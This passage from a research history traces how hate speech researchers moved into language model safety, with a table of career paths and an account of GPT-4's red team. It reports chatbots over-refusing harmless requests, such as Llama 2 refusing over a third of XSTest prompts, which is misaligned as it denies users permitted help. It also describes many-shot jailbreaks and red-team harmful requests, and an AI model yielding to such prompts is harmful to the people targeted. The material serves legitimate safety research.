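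The review cites Nozza's 2021 experiments, a survey of abusive language detection across topics and languages by Pamungkas and colleagues, and a study by Nigatu and Raji of harmful content that Amharic speakers encountered on YouTube. The reviewers also thank Nozza. Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach, two of the 2023 GPT-4 paper's three authors, also co-wrote this review, so they were citing the older field within two years of that paper. The citations do not show when they first learned of it.

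The review by Yong and colleagues still separates the fields because it selected publications by the words "safe" and "safety", which a paper on detecting hate speech may never use. The gap it measured is real for research described as safety research, but its count probably leaves out much of the published work on abuse and other harmful text in other languages.

The August 2026 review by Lemofouet and colleagues has 53 references. Seven have toxicity, hate speech or moderation as a main subject, and all seven date from 2024 or later. Only four of the 53 references predate 2023. Three of those are about training or testing language models in general, and one is about how to report a systematic review.

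This absence follows largely from the reviewers' selection rules. Their search terms required a mention of language models, and they kept only studies about the safety of such models in multilingual or low-resource settings. Four of the twelve reviewers had co-written *AfriHate*, a dataset of hateful and abusive tweets in 15 African languages, but the review does not cite it even when discussing the shortage of African safety benchmarks. Leaving it out is consistent with the rules, because *AfriHate* was not designed to test whether a chatbot refuses harmful requests. However, a reader using the review to find African-language material on harmful text would miss the largest collection.

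The same references show a much stronger link through their authors. At least 12 of the 53 have an author who has also published on hate speech or toxicity. Animesh Mukherjee co-wrote Aluru and colleagues' transfer experiments in 2020 and the 2023 tests of ChatGPT as a hate speech classifier. In 2025 he co-wrote *Soteria*, a paper presenting a method that reduces a model's harmful answers in a given language by adjusting the small parts of the model most responsible for them. Marta Costa-jussà, who led Meta's study of insults added by translation, co-wrote a 2025 comparison of ways to detect toxicity across languages. Roy Ka-Wei Lee co-wrote five of the references, including the *SEAHateCheck* tests, a moderation classifier for Singapore and a safety training method for Singlish, the local variety of English.

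### Following two fixed groups

Tracing what everyone on an older project did next is a fairer test of whether researchers moved into safety than searching safety papers, which leaves out those who didn't move. Two such groups are the five researchers who wrote Multilingual HateCheck and the nine who organised OffensEval 2020. In the table, "both" means that a researcher has published on hateful or offensive language and on the safety of language models since the start of 2023.

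| Researcher | Work before 2023 | Work since | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Multilingual HateCheck** | | | |
| Paul Röttger | Hate speech tests and datasets | Hate speech, chatbot safety | Both |
| Bertie Vidgen | Abusive language datasets and tests | Chatbot safety benchmarks | Moved |
| Zeerak Talat | Abusive language datasets | Abusive language, stereotypes in language models | Both, on a broad definition of safety |
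| Debora Nozza | Transfer of hate speech classifiers | Hate speech detection | Stayed |
| Haitham Seelawi | Arabic language understanding | – | Unclassified |
| **OffensEval 2020** | | | |
| Preslav Nakov | Offensive language, false news | Offensive language, chatbot safety | Both |
| Leon Derczynski | Danish offensive language, rumours | Security of language models | Moved |
| Marcos Zampieri | Offensive language | Offensive language | Stayed |
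| Hamdy Mubarak | Arabic offensive language | Arabic language technology | Mainly other subjects |
| Sara Rosenthal | English OffensEval data | Answering questions from documents | Mainly other subjects |
| Pepa Atanasova | English OffensEval data, fact-checking | Explaining models' decisions | Mainly other subjects |
| Georgi Karadzhov | English OffensEval data | How groups deliberate | Mainly other subjects |
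| Çağrı Çöltekin | Turkish offensive language | Parliamentary debates | Mainly other subjects |
| Zeses Pitenis | Greek offensive language | – | Unclassified |

Of the twelve researchers who can be classified, two moved from hateful or offensive language to language model safety, three work in both fields, two stayed in the original field, and five turned mainly to other subjects. Five of the twelve have therefore worked on language model safety, or four if research on stereotypes does not count. Seelawi and Pitenis cannot be classified from their published work.

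Three of the four classifiable Multilingual HateCheck authors took up language model safety, compared with two of the eight OffensEval organisers. The HateCheck team specialised in finding faults in models with hand-written tests, a skill that carries over directly to chatbots. Many of the OffensEval organisers were general language researchers who had contributed one dataset. This difference in background may explain the gap, but with so few people that is only a guess, and neither group is a random sample of hate speech researchers.

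Vidgen led the 2024 paper that introduced the AI safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The benchmark's first version tested only conversations in English. Derczynski created garak, an open-source program that automatically tests language models for weaknesses such as jailbreaks, and joined the chip maker Nvidia to work on model security.

Nakov's record shows that experience with several languages may have little effect on a researcher's first tests in a new field. He had helped run OffensEval in five languages. In August 2023 he co-wrote *Do-Not-Answer*, an English set of requests that a well-behaved chatbot should decline. That October, Yong and colleagues cited it as one of several examples of safety work focused on English. In 2024 he and his colleagues published a Chinese dataset, which *Schützen* (2026), a safety test for Bulgarian and German, cites. He has since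 co-written a test for Kazakh and Russian and another for the languages of Singapore.

Yong and colleagues cite an OffensEval organiser, but for his work on chatbots. Wang and colleagues likewise cite an Arabic language model benchmark that Mubarak co-wrote. Neither paper cites OffensEval itself.

### Röttger's path from HateCheck to chatbots

Röttger's career is the most direct connection between the two fields. He led *HateCheck* as a doctoral student at Oxford, and it won a Stanford competition for tools that audit AI systems. According to his profile at MilaNLP, the Bocconi University research group he later joined, he also co-founded Rewire, a start-up that built software for detecting harmful content. As its chief technology officer for two years, he built a team of more than ten people who worked for clients including Google and Meta. ActiveFence, a larger online safety company, bought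 Rewire in March 2023.

OpenAI approached him in autumn 2022 to join the red team for GPT-4, a group of outside experts who tried to make the unreleased model misbehave. According to *'The risk surface is massive'* (Smith, 2023), he asked for things such as a recruitment message for a terrorist group, advice on self-harm and a profile for a white nationalist's Twitter account. When the model complied, he reported it. OpenAI then dealt with the problem, and the model declined when he later tried the same request.

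Multilingual HateCheck had appeared only months earlier. Before GPT-4's release, then, OpenAI had recruited someone who had just measured how unevenly classifiers worked in ten languages other than English. Its filter team had already trained on his English test cases. However, the requests that Smith quotes are all in English, and the interview does not mention comparing languages. There is no public sign that OpenAI asked him to apply his expertise in multilingual failures.

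Röttger told Smith that making a model harmless conflicts with making it helpful, because a model that follows every instruction will follow harmful ones too. For his next project, he and five colleagues, including Vidgen, released XSTest in August 2023 to measure how often chatbots make the opposite mistake of refusing harmless requests that look dangerous. It has 250 harmless requests of ten kinds and 200 harmful ones for contrast. One harmless request asks how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, with the instructions Meta originally supplied, refused more than a third of the harmless requests outright.

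XSTest applies *HateCheck*'s method of contrasting harmful and harmless cases to requests and refusals. Hate speech researchers had therefore brought the problem of over-flagging into language model safety before the October papers appeared. Those papers measured only harmful answers, and XSTest could not fill that gap because it was only in English.

Paul Röttger's later work joined the two subjects more closely. In 2024, he, Fabio Pernisi and Dirk Hovy published a study of many-shot jailbreaks in Italian, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of a chatbot answering harmful requests and then adds a new request. They wrote an Italian dataset and tested four families of open models. The models behaved unsafely after only a few examples, and did so more often as the number of examples grew.

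In another of these studies, from 2025, researchers told 16 models to answer as people of 15 social identities, based on gender, race, religion and disability, and counted how often the models refused harmless tasks. Some identities raised the refusal rate in some models, but the choice of model mattered more, and identity had less effect in more capable models. Classifiers make a similar mistake when they flag harmless posts for naming a minority.

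*SafetyPrompts* (2024), which Röttger led and Vidgen co-wrote, was the first systematic review of open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. It covers more than 100 datasets and finds a clear lack of them in languages other than English. It also finds that developers report results on only a small share of the available datasets when they release a model, and that each developer chooses different ones. Developers could therefore ignore even the multilingual datasets that existed.

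Röttger is now a lecturer at Oxford who mainly studies the safety and social effects of language models, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Paul Röttger*. He also still researches hate speech. Since 2023 he has co-authored *HateDay*, *AfriHate* and a German dataset of about 11,000 examples that annotators wrote or chose to fool existing classifiers.

### The other testers of GPT-4

Röttger was one of about 50 people on the red team. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of them, reports that each spent 10 to 40 hours on the work over several months. Most of those interviewed earned about $100 an hour. They included chemists, lawyers, teachers and security researchers, mainly from the United States and Europe.

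At least one other tester, Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, came from research on toxic text. He had co-written *RealToxicityPrompts* and *ToxiGen*, and he told Murgia that OpenAI had done well at removing overt toxicity from GPT-4. He later co-wrote *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024) and helped develop a filter for chatbot conversations in 17 languages (2025). Some of the researchers who had measured toxic output in English before 2023 therefore went on to build multilingual safety tools.

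Roya Pakzad, the tester best placed to notice a language gap, had a different background. She founded a non-profit that works on technology and human rights. She tested GPT-4 in English and Farsi for bias about gender, race and religion, especially about head coverings, and found open stereotypes about marginalised groups even in later versions. The model also invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi than in English.

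So at least one person compared languages before the release and found GPT-4 worse in Farsi. Pakzad's tests are good evidence of an early warning about bias and accuracy in other languages, but not about refusals. Murgia does not report that Pakzad got a harmful answer in Farsi to a request that the model had refused in English. Nicholas and Bhatia later cited a case of that kind from another press report.

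Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only tester from Africa. He found that the model gave prejudiced answers about particular groups and sometimes seemed to address him as a white person would. One tester could hardly cover the continent's languages, and Murgia does not say whether Gollo tested the model in any language besides English.

### Where the 2023 authors came from

Most of the researchers who wrote the October papers came from general research on multilingual language models. Before the GPT-4 paper, Yong had led a study of whether language models could write text that mixes South-East Asian languages with English. Deng, Zhang and their colleagues at Alibaba's research laboratory had tested language models on recognising positive and negative opinions. Some of them had also built a set of exam questions in several languages, and they later worked on SeaLLM, a family of models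 for South-East Asia.

This background prepared them to notice the problem, because they knew that GPT-4 could write reasonably well in many languages. A hate speech researcher who had watched classifiers fail in Hindi might instead have expected a chatbot to misunderstand harmful Hindi requests and give useless answers.

Of the three papers, only *All Languages Matter* is known to come from a group that had already worked on content moderation. The group also had experience with translation and with jailbreaks that hide a request in a cipher. Wang, the paper's first author, did the research as an intern at the technology company Tencent, under mentors who had studied ChatGPT as a translator. His earlier work on moderation concerned disguised text in English and Chinese, not the transfer of classifiers between languages.

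### Hate speech research since 2023

The field's own workshop has also accepted research on language model safety. The Workshop on Online Abuse and Harms, where Röttger and colleagues presented Multilingual HateCheck in 2022, began in 2017 as a workshop on abusive language online and took its broader name in 2020. Its 2024 proceedings include *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, which describes a filter that recognises jailbreak prompts. One paper does not show how much of the programme covers such work.

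Hate speech detection has remained an active field of its own. In 2026, Bokaei and colleagues published their transfer tests in 14 languages, Tonneau and colleagues published their audit of what Twitter removed, and Ng and colleagues published the *SEAHateCheck* tests. These projects use language models as classifiers or compare them with older classifiers, but they still study whether software can recognise abuse that people have posted.

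Zampieri, Rosenthal and Nakov also tested language models on data from the earlier competitions in *OffensEval 2023*. They measured how well the models label offensive posts, which shows that researchers can adopt language models without studying refusals and jailbreaks.

Nozza and Röttger worked together again on a 2025 paper about moderation tailored to each user, also listed under *Paul Röttger*. People disagree about which posts are hateful, so a classifier that learns one person's preferences can match that person's judgements better than a single classifier for everyone. The paper found that full personalisation made users better off on average but let through hate speech that is illegal in many countries, especially for users who tolerate extreme content. Adding a second classifier that enforces the legal limit and overrides the personal one prevented many of these violations and left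 users only slightly worse off.
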